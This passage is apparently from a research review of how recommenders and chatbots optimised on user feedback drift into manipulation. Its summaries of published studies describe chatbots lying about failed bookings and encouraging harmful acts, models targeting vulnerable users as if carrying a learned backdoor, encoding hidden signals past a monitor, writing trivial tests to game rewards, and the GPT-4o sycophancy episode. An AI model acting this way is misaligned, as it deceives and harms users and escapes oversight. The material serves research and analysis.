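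To check that the correlation could cause failure by itself, they tried Q-learning with γ at 0 and no population. The program estimates the average immediate reward of each action, takes the better one 90 percent of the time, and otherwise picks at random. If its previous choices were evenly split, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and it would defect. But the program usually repeats its previous action, so its experience of cooperating comes mainly from steps that followed cooperation, and its experience of defecting includes many steps that followed defection. This raises the estimate for cooperating and lowers the one for defecting until the two are nearly equal.

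In 3 of 5 runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Those runs belong to a set of 30, of which 10 failed. The failures occurred only when Krueger and colleagues started each run in a cooperative state and gave the program an invented memory of defecting twice in a row for a reward of −1/2. Without that start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a program with γ at 0 can behave as if it cared about the future, but gives little reason to expect this of Q-learning in general.

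### A simulated news site, and a remedy that failed there

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article each visitor will click and puts one at the top of the page. The simulation assumes that this makes readers of that type more interested in that type of article, based on evidence that people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. Readers of that type also become more or less likely to visit again, depending on how much the top article interested them.

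The rules of this simulation make every recommender change its readers. Population-based training made the changes larger over 20 trials, with 20 copies of the recommender ranked by accuracy every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster, readers' interests drifted sooner and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up nearly the whole audience.

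When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, though, the extra drift appeared only above 60 percent accuracy. Below that level, population-based training was associated with less drift than ordinary training. If real systems behave the same way, a company that tests a weak early version of its recommender could miss a problem that appears in the finished one. The pattern also depended on the settings, and held when the audience began as a roughly even mix of types and changed faster than individual readers' interests did.

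Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, in which the trainer rotates the copies of the program among the groups of users at every step. If a copy gives up reward to improve its users, the next copy gets the benefit and the first copy's ranking suffers. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20 percent with ten copies and one-step intervals. It also eliminated the failures of Q-learning.

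On the simulated news site, context swapping had no clear effect on the drift under population-based training, and under ordinary training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the technique is unsuited to this setting because each group of readers drifts in its own direction, so a program that has learned to serve one group is soon poorly prepared for the next. Real audiences probably differ from one another at least as much as the simulated ones did.

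### Recommenders that are myopic only on paper

Population-based training is a specialised technique, but a common commercial practice can also lengthen a system's horizon unintentionally. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that predicts, for each video, how long the viewer will keep watching during the rest of the session, and shows the video with the highest prediction. Many engineers would call this system myopic, since it makes one choice at a time and has no planning component.

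The predictions come from past sessions, however, and the length of a session depends on everything the recommender showed after the first video. Each time the company deploys the model, records new sessions and retrains it, the new predictions include the value of the recommender's own later choices. In RL, estimating the long-term value of the current policy is called *policy evaluation*, and switching to the actions with the highest estimates is called *policy improvement*. Alternating between them is a standard way to find the policy with the highest long-term reward.

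Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a recommender is the longest horizon among the measures it predicts. YouTube trained on session watch time in 2016. Pinterest's method of feeding later saves and downloads to its ranking models appears to have the same structure. The equivalence holds only if the predictions are accurate enough and viewers' responses stay stable between rounds. Commercial systems also filter and reorder the results. Nobody has established how much these complications weaken the effect.

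How a company chooses between versions also matters. If engineers run several myopic feeds for three months and keep the one whose users click most at the end, they are doing by hand much the same thing as population-based training. The selection pressure is weak because a company compares a handful of versions rather than a thousand, but a discount factor of 0 does not remove it.

### Narrower tastes without any incentive

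A completely myopic recommender can still change its users, because people respond to what they see. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models this with a single user whose interest in each item is a number, μ. The chance that she clicks on an item is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so an interest of 0 means a 50 percent chance. For most purposes, the paper assumes that clicking on an item raises her interest in it and ignoring it lowers her interest, so she becomes more likely to repeat whichever she did.

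They call her interests *degenerate* if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. In a simple version of the model, her interest in an item is multiplied by 1 + k each time the feed shows it. If k is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to about 6.7 after 20 showings and keeps growing with further showings. If k is −0.1, it shrinks to about 0.12 and continues towards zero. The recommender controls how often she sees the item, but whether repetition increases or reduces her interest depends on her.

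Jiang and colleagues also prove results for interests that change partly at random. If an interest always has a chance of rising further when it is above some threshold, and of falling further when it is below, it will eventually pass any limit, although it may come back. If changes have a maximum size, and strong likes and dislikes grow stronger on average by at least some fixed amount, the interest goes to one extreme and stays there. These conditions are mild, but they concern an item that the user keeps seeing forever.

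In their simulation, five recommenders each selected five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. Clicks changed the user's interest by different amounts for different items, and reduced it for some. One recommender selected items at random, and two were bandits. The "oracle" had exact information about the user's current interests and showed her the five items she liked most, which makes it a perfect myopic recommender. The "optimal oracle" showed the five items whose appeal would grow fastest with clicks, which gets the most clicks in the long run.

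The user's interests changed under all five recommenders. Under every one except the random recommender, the items she saw and her strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. The optimal oracle changed her interests fastest by a wide margin, followed by the ordinary oracle and the two bandits. The random recommender changed them far more slowly.

In this model, myopia removes the incentive to change people and slows the change, but does not stop it. The ordinary oracle narrowed the user's tastes even though changing her brought it no benefit at any step. The optimal oracle, which benefited greatly from changing her, did so even faster.

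Both oracles had perfect knowledge and still pushed interests to extremes, so better predictions did not prevent the problem. Some continuing random choice and a steadily growing pool of items did help. When the pool grew in proportion to time, both bandits and the random recommender stopped pushing interests to extremes, but the oracles did not, because they could keep returning to the same few items.

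The model leaves out other people and any connection between items, so a user's taste for one crime drama has no effect on her taste for another. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that this doesn't match how most recommenders work, because collaborative filtering recommends items to a user based on what similar users chose. Through the missing connections, a narrowing of the user's tastes could spread from one item to a whole category, or she could discover things she would never have found otherwise.

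Later models include such connections, and most still show narrowing. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) models users who favour content that confirms what they already think, and derives mathematically that recommendations become less diverse and users more alike. It also offers four countermeasures, but each makes recommendations somewhat less accurate.

Results from simulations based on real purchase records are less settled. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported that the feedback loop between recommender and customer made each person's Amazon purchases more diverse, while overall demand became concentrated on a few popular items. Four months later the same team revised the finding about individual purchases in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which added listening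 records from the music service Last.fm and followed the simulated users over time. Users who took more of their choices from the recommender ended up with more varied consumption than those who took fewer. But at any fixed rate of following recommendations, each user's consumption became less varied over time under every recommender tested.

The 2026 result is weaker evidence against recommenders than it first appears. How often users followed the recommender mainly affected how varied their consumption was at the start, and had little effect on how that variety changed later. When these simulated users choose for themselves, 40 percent of the options they consider are items they have often chosen before, and another 40 percent are items popular with everyone, so part of the narrowing may come from habits built into the simulated users. The study also measures what users consume, which can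 narrow without their preferences narrowing.

If a myopic recommender does narrow people's tastes, the choice of algorithm changes people even though training has not taught the system to change them. The system has no incentive to change them that a designer could remove, so to fix the drift the designer has to change what the feed shows.

### What a longer horizon makes possible and worthwhile

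Researchers have disagreed about which horizon is safest. Krueger and colleagues favour keeping systems short-sighted, but others have given examples of harmful influence with a horizon of one step. A YouTube engineer has argued that a longer horizon can remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, gives influence more time to make up for any reward lost at first, and makes the long-term drawbacks of influence count.

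Possibility is the simplest of these. If it takes ten steps to talk someone into a new belief, a system that trains on five-step episodes never completes the plan, so it cannot learn that the plan works. The system might still produce the same change by accident, as Jiang's oracle did.

To show how influence can repay its cost, Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such content, and rates being shown it at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same content at +100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original state. In his original state he rates inaction at +10, a value that comes from a mathematically identical example in the paper's appendix, about an AI personal trainer. Suppose the system adds up the ratings that Bob gives at each step,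 in whatever state he is then in:

| Horizon | Shows conspiracy theories at every step | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

The best policy leaves Bob alone if the horizon is one or two steps and converts him if it is three or more. If the steps continue forever and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, converting Bob is worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) and inaction is worth 10/(1 − γ), so conversion is better when γ exceeds 0.55. Every commercial recommender described earlier that had a stated discount factor used a value above 0.55, but this threshold depends entirely on the numbers chosen for Bob.

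Myopia protects Bob only while he is in his original state. A myopic system would not have converted him, but if he already believes in conspiracies when he comes to it, he rates seeing more of them at +100 and inaction at −100. The system will therefore show him more at every step, and he will never return to his earlier views.

### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that the pattern in Bob's case holds more generally under certain conditions. Their theorem covers a user with two possible ways of evaluating what the system does, the original θ₀ and the changed θ₁. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that nothing happens by chance. It also assumes that one particular action, in a state the system can reach, switches the user from θ₀ to θ₁, and that she can never switch back.

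Let r̄ be the average reward per step over an endless run, with each step evaluated by the user as she is at the time. The theorem compares the average after the change with the best average available without it. Suppose there is a policy π for which

r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where s′ is the state just after the change, s₀ is the starting state, the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the user, and ε is some positive number. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, all the best policies change her.

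If the changed user yields more reward per step than the original user ever could, a long enough horizon makes it optimal to change her, however much reward is lost at first. The proof works because the system takes this loss only once but keeps gaining afterwards. Over h steps the total gain grows at least as fast as εh, so it eventually exceeds any fixed loss. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because he can change back, but the arithmetic is the same.

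The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and it may need to be very long. If a feed loses 100 clicks while changing a reader and then gains one extra click per thousand recommendations, it needs a horizon of about 100,000 recommendations to break even. The Effective Altruism Forum post's doubt about small gains also applies here. The theorem establishes when an incentive exists, but not whether training reveals it.

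### When a longer view protects the user

The third effect of a longer horizon benefits the user. Clickbait, meaning headlines that promise more than the article delivers, gets more clicks today but makes readers trust the feed less. Carroll and colleagues use it as an example of influence that is optimal with a one-step horizon but not with a longer one.

As an invented example, suppose a trusting reader clicks on honest headlines with probability 0.30 and on clickbait with probability 0.45, but after one piece of clickbait she clicks on anything with probability only 0.10. A myopic feed shows her the clickbait. Over two steps, clickbait brings 0.55 expected clicks and honest headlines bring 0.60. Over ten steps, the totals are 1.35 and 3.00. A feed that plans ahead will therefore keep her trust, at least until the last step it counts, when showing clickbait no longer reduces the clicks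 it counts later.

The feed gains nothing from the reader's disillusionment, which is a side effect of getting the first click. A feed with a one-step horizon therefore has no instrumental control incentive on her trust, as Everitt and colleagues define the term. Carroll and colleagues deliberately use a broader definition, which counts any case where all the best policies leave the user's preferences different from what they would have been if the system had done nothing. The broader definition is more useful for judging whether short-sighted training is safe, because the reader loses her trust whether or not the feed gains from the loss.

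Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that the approach worked. But they also warn that a horizon long enough to stop rewarding clickbait may be long enough for a system to learn to increase its reward by making viewing addictive. It is an open question whether real recommenders have learned to do this.

There also isn't always a single horizon length above or below which influence is the better policy. In one of the paper's constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the user loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns rewards that start at 9 and fall by 1 each step as the effect wears off. Influence is the better policy for horizons from 6 to 15 steps and the worse one for all others. Shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would therefore create an incentive to influence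 the user. To choose a safe horizon, a designer would need to know how the reward from each kind of influence changes over time, and platforms rarely know this about their users.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A purely myopic system also gives up the benefits of planning. A tutoring system trained only on the student's next response has no incentive to assign a hard exercise that would help the student next week. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA) as a way to keep some foresight without rewarding a system for the later effects of its actions.

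In place of the discounted total that ordinary RL uses, MONA credits an action with the sum of only two terms:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later on. For a news feed, rᴵ might be the click and rᴬ an editor's opinion of whether the article will leave the reader better informed. If a run of crime stories makes her click more next week, the feed gets no credit for those clicks. It would show the crime stories for the sake of next week only if the editor thought them worthwhile.

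Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that a system trained this way has a control incentive on the present state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. Under ordinary RL, the incentive extends to every later step. With short-sighted training, a feed therefore has no incentive to use today's recommendation to change the reader's opinions in a way that raises tomorrow's reward.

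None of the experiments involved changing a user, but one has a similar structure. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct and how many the program passed. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its program could easily pass. It lowered the standard for its own program, much as a chatbot might lower a user's expectations before answering her question. Under MONA, the model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

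In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications, then accepted or rejected them using only the summaries. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for some applicants. With MONA, the model did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

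The protection works only if the overseer judges whether a plan seems good without waiting to see its results. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment, but let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and based the approval on the result. The hidden signalling returned. A company that adjusted its editor's scores according to which articles brought readers back would probably undo the protection in the same way, because the approval would again depend on what the recommendations had done to people.

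MONA also doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. One flattering reply is enough to get a better rating, so there is no later reward to remove. The system also still gains by persuading the overseer that a bad action will turn out well. If the overseer is the user, rating each reply as it comes, the system still has an incentive to flatter or mislead her, which makes her approval unreliable.

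The main drawback of MONA is that it can miss good strategies that nobody would have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have scored it badly, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. A recommender trained this way would similarly miss any surprising sequence of articles that happened to serve readers well. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised in January 2025 against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose misbehaviour developers could still expect to notice and correct. They recommended it for cases where developers could not rely on noticing misbehaviour.

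## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Even a chatbot trained only to maximise a user's immediate rating can get higher ratings by flattering the user or hiding a failure. Whether training makes a chatbot behave this way depends on how often users rate bad replies highly.

Companies still have reasons to train chatbots on users' ratings. The ratings are free, satisfied users tend to come back, and ratings can teach a chatbot to adapt to different people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) acknowledge these advantages in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* and simulate what can go wrong. They call a user *gameable* if a chatbot can use harmful means to get positive feedback from her. *Gameable feedback* is the approval a chatbot can get this way.

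### Why approval is gameable

A user who asks whether her business plan is sound may rate a warm yes higher than an accurate list of the plan's flaws. With a thumbs-up button, she also rates the advice when she reads it, perhaps a year before the business fails. Some other designs collect ratings after the consequences are known.

A user can rate only what she sees. If she asks a chatbot to book a flight, she can't see the booking software run, so she relies on the chatbot to tell her what happened. Williams and colleagues add that a few users may reward bad behaviour on purpose because they want more of it.

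Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied six months of posts and comments by about 54,000 people on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the chatbot's flattery irritating, and some tested for it by proposing bad ideas to see whether the chatbot would object. But people who were dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation and valued it. This suggests that some of the people most likely to reward validation are also those whom misplaced validation could hurt most, though people who discuss flattery on Reddit are not a representative sample of users, and the study did not look at ratings.

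Paid annotators have many of the same weaknesses as users. But a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user tells the chatbot about herself as she talks, so the chatbot can learn what works on people like her.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training. They trained it further with a version of *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization*, a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad. The method suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which lack the pairs of competing replies used to train a standard reward model.

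In each round, the chatbot talked with a large number of simulated users. Other language models played these users and rated the replies. The researchers kept the conversations with especially high or especially low ratings, and trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones. The retrained chatbot then started the next round, and this went on until its ratings stopped rising. The conversations grew out of 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

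| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful she wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage her, and even advise her on how to do it |
| Booking | Anything but news that the booking had failed | Lie about the booking, or steer her away from it |
| Advice | The rest of the conversation, if she had tried something harmful and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks, so that she would try it |
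| Politics | Agreement with her opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At the start, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some bad advice and a strong tendency to agree with users about politics. It learned the harmful behaviours within a few rounds of training, and they became more extreme as training went on. Williams and colleagues had not expected this to happen so easily, because the best-rated replies were often ones that safety training had taught the model to avoid, and the method cannot search for new strategies but only reinforce what the model happens to say. An early trial with a different training method gave similar results, which suggests that the problem lies in the ratings rather than the algorithm.

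The booking setting produced the most varied behaviour. The chatbot's booking tool always returned an error, which the user could not see. Sometimes the chatbot told the user that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to discourage her from travelling, for example by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in such weather. At other times it ignored the error and asked for more details, as if it had not yet tried to book. A real customer who was falsely told she had a booking would find out at the airport, after she had already given the chatbot a good rating.

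In most of these settings, the chatbot takes advantage of what the user already wants or believes, or of what she cannot see, so it doesn't need to change her. Williams and colleagues therefore call this "gaming" feedback and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in a person.

In the advice setting, by contrast, the user is undecided, and the chatbot's reply affects what she does, which affects her next rating. Evans and Kasirzadeh described the same kind of path from action to user to reward for recommenders, and the chatbot learned to use it during training. However, the simulation guaranteed that the harmful choice would be a pleasant experience, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic.

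### When two users in a hundred are gameable

Few real people would give a therapist top marks for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which gameable users rewarded such encouragement and everyone else rewarded sound advice. The gameable users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds implied that they made up their own minds.

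Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to pick them out. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave appropriate advice to everyone else.

Such a small group was enough because the chatbot could treat its members differently from other users. Suppose that 98 out of 100 users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice, and two give it only to encouragement. A chatbot that treats everyone alike can get at most 98 thumbs-up, while one that can tell the two groups apart can get 100. Exploiting the two doesn't reduce the approval it gets from the other 98, so training doesn't discourage it as long as the model can recognise them.

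The targeting persisted when the profiles no longer described anyone as gullible, because the model used other differences between the two groups. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a *backdoor*, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular cue. An attacker normally has to plant a backdoor, but here ordinary training on ratings created one. Williams and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that remembers past conversations could learn cues specific to one person.

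Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. An inspector reading conversations at random would have to read 50, on average, to find one with a gameable user.

### How the model justified what it had learned

To see how the trained model explained its behaviour, Williams and colleagues then had a version trained with 10 percent gameable users write out its reasoning in private before it replied, which it had not done during training. They compared conversations in which the same user had either gameable or independent traits.

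In its reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. It often proposed to manipulate or deceive her for her own benefit, and it sometimes misread her situation to reach that conclusion. In rare cases it stated a harmful aim without justifying it. Williams and colleagues call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning*, after the human habit of building arguments for a conclusion one already favours. They speculate that the model had absorbed the justifications it used on users.

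A language model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produces its answer, so these transcripts do not prove that the model intended to manipulate anyone. However, developers who monitor a chatbot by reading its reasoning could miss manipulative answers, because the motives stated in these transcripts were mostly kind.

### Remedies and tests that gave false comfort

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce harmful behaviour by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75 percent of the training data.

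The researchers also used a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, whatever the user's rating. They tested versions of this judge that used a general question about harm, a list of written principles, or a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a further version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

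In the booking setting, filtering changed how the chatbot deceived users. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, because the judge caught such lies, and learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to detect. This may be worse for users, who would eventually find out about a missing ticket but might never realise that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip to cover up an error.

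Filtering had a different weakness in the therapy and politics settings. The judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that passed. A judge that evaluates each conversation separately can miss a pattern that the chatbot learns from thousands of them.

Standard safety tests did not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often barely changed, even for the most harmful models. When only 2 percent of users had been gameable, the scores were the same as before training. Models trained on the extra safety data sometimes scored better than the original, although they still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. A general benchmark is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger a targeted behaviour. Only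 the developer has the conversations used in training and can easily look for the behaviour there.

Newer tests come closer to the conditions in which such behaviour would appear. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in 1,000 four-turn conversations each, with simulated users who had defined personalities and vulnerabilities. A judge model scored every conversation for 15 kinds of manipulation, from flattery to false urgency. Sycophantic feedback was among the most common. Four of the five most capable models compared, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, had the highest manipulation scores. GPT-5.4 was just as capable but scored much lower, so capability does not seem to make manipulation inevitable. Because the benchmark tests finished models, whose developers used many kinds of training, it cannot show whether user ratings led to the manipulation.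 Nobody has yet tried it on a model known to target a small group of users.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

Williams and colleagues found the same harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest (27 billion parameters), even though they had tuned the training less carefully.

In exploratory runs, the researchers rewarded the chatbot for ratings over as many as ten turns of conversation, but training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond what one or two turns had produced. The researchers blame the training method and expect better methods to make long-range manipulation more effective. They may be right, but these experiments do not support that prediction. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn to exploit users with almost no planning, but they do not show what it might learn over weeks of conversation with the same person.

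Language models played the users in place of real people, and their instructions determined what they would reward. The therapy result follows from those instructions, much as the polarizing feed in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation followed from a rule about opposing posts.

Williams and colleagues reply that the ratings need to be realistic for only a small minority of users. They argue that anyone who accepts that a few percent of people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful should take the result seriously. They add that an experiment on real users would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

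The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Gameable users plausibly exist, but the simulation leaves out the noise in real ratings. A real user may give a thumbs-up because she is in a good mood, or reward flattery on Monday and complain about it on Tuesday. The simulated gameable users were consistent and had recognisable profiles. With real ratings, a small group's influence on training could be much harder to detect, for both the model and the developer.

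### A study with human judges, and a challenge to it

For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cited a study from about the same time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on rewards that imitated human judgement, then asked people whether the models' answers were correct. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to check an answer to a question about a long text. In another, ten students had ten minutes to check a computer program, which they could run on their own test cases. Participants earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

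Training made the answers more convincing but hardly more accurate. The table gives the rise in the share of all answers that people approved, in percentage points, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of how people judge such answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
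| Questions, model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest test cases | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators were just as careful after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained model invented more plausible quotations and statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

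Williams and colleagues argued that if paid evaluators can be misled like this, users should be even easier to mislead, since a chatbot has more information about them. The evaluator study has since drawn serious criticism, including from Micah Carroll, who co-led the simulation work that relied on it.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the program had cut the texts in the question task so short that about 87 percent of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the text at all. Neither model could reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could only make the answers more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated this training, the resulting models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent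 of the time.

They then reran one of the two question experiments with the full texts, a newer model, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they removed the full texts but kept the new model and prompt, accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen. The result of Wen and colleagues therefore seems to depend on the model or prompt as well as on the missing texts.

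The critics did not repeat the human study or the other question experiment. For programming, they found milder faults of the same kind. About a third of the task descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. According to the critics, the original study's first author defended the limited information as deliberate, since human judges often work without the full text, but the paper had not mentioned it.

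The study is now weak evidence about normal training with paid annotators, but it is more relevant to user ratings than its critics suggest. People often ask chatbots about things they cannot check, so they rate the answers from much the same position as a reward model that has not seen the text. The human evaluators' mistakes were real, and they show what such a reward can produce. The study does not measure how often real ratings are that uninformed. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

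### Companion chatbots selected for engagement

Companies had begun to optimize chatbots for their users' reactions before either study. Chai Research runs an app on which people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these chatbots more engaging.

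The chatbot used a language model trained further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. For each turn, the model wrote several possible replies, and a scoring model chose which one to send. The scoring model had learned from 50 million partial conversations, none labelled by hand, to predict signs of engagement, such as whether the user would send another message, ask for a different reply or give a high star rating.

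In live tests, using the scoring model made conversations up to 70 percent longer than with the same chatbot alone. In groups of at least 10,000 new users, retention over the following month rose by more than 30 percent. More data kept improving the results, with no sign of a limit.

The system used the scores to pick the most engaging of several replies, without changing the language model that wrote them. It was therefore not RL, though Irvine and colleagues called it a first step towards RL. The distinction matters less to users, who get replies optimised for engagement either way. The researchers assumed that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves, and their tests did not measure whether users were better off.

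Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimize for user feedback. In one, a man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on Chai's platform. The researchers think the company's pursuit of engagement could have contributed, because the published screenshots resemble the messages their own models learned to produce. This is a conjecture, since a chatbot without such training might have written the same messages.

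### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case in a major product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its chatbots by RL on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as those for accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

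Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable replies, had probably made the shift larger. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations had made the sycophancy worse.

Before release, the new version scored satisfactorily on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the positive results from users over the testers'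 unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong with the model. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then made sycophancy tests part of its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to run trials with volunteers before some releases and to give users more choice over the chatbot's personality.

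OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback. This longer time horizon has the same mixed effects as it does for recommenders. It would discourage flattery that users come to regret, but not flattery that they come to depend on.

The episode is strong evidence that approval can be gamed in practice, since real users in a live test preferred the more sycophantic version, or at least did not object to it. It is weaker evidence that RL on ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its diagnosis as preliminary, and did not publish a comparison with a version that lacked only the rating signal. OpenAI's explanation is plausible partly because it matches predictions from the simulations, but that match is not independent evidence for it.

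The company used ratings both to train the model and, along with usage, to decide whether to release it. Even if the new reward signal had contributed nothing, a version that became sycophantic by accident would have had an advantage in the release decision, just as population-based training favoured copies with behaviour they had not learned from any reward. Removing ratings from the training would not have removed this advantage.

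Neither of OpenAI's accounts contains evidence that GPT-4o had learned to change its users or to single out vulnerable ones. A model can get good ratings by agreeing with what users already think. The accounts don't establish whether such agreement changes users, which would require studies of the users themselves.

### Whether RL teaches a model to please its grader

A chatbot could flatter users simply because flattering replies earned good ratings during training. Or it could have learned a more general strategy of working out what its raters want and providing it. The second would be more worrying, because the chatbot could find new ways to win approval in situations its training didn't cover.

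In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, which in this study was mainly a program that scores computer code. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers.

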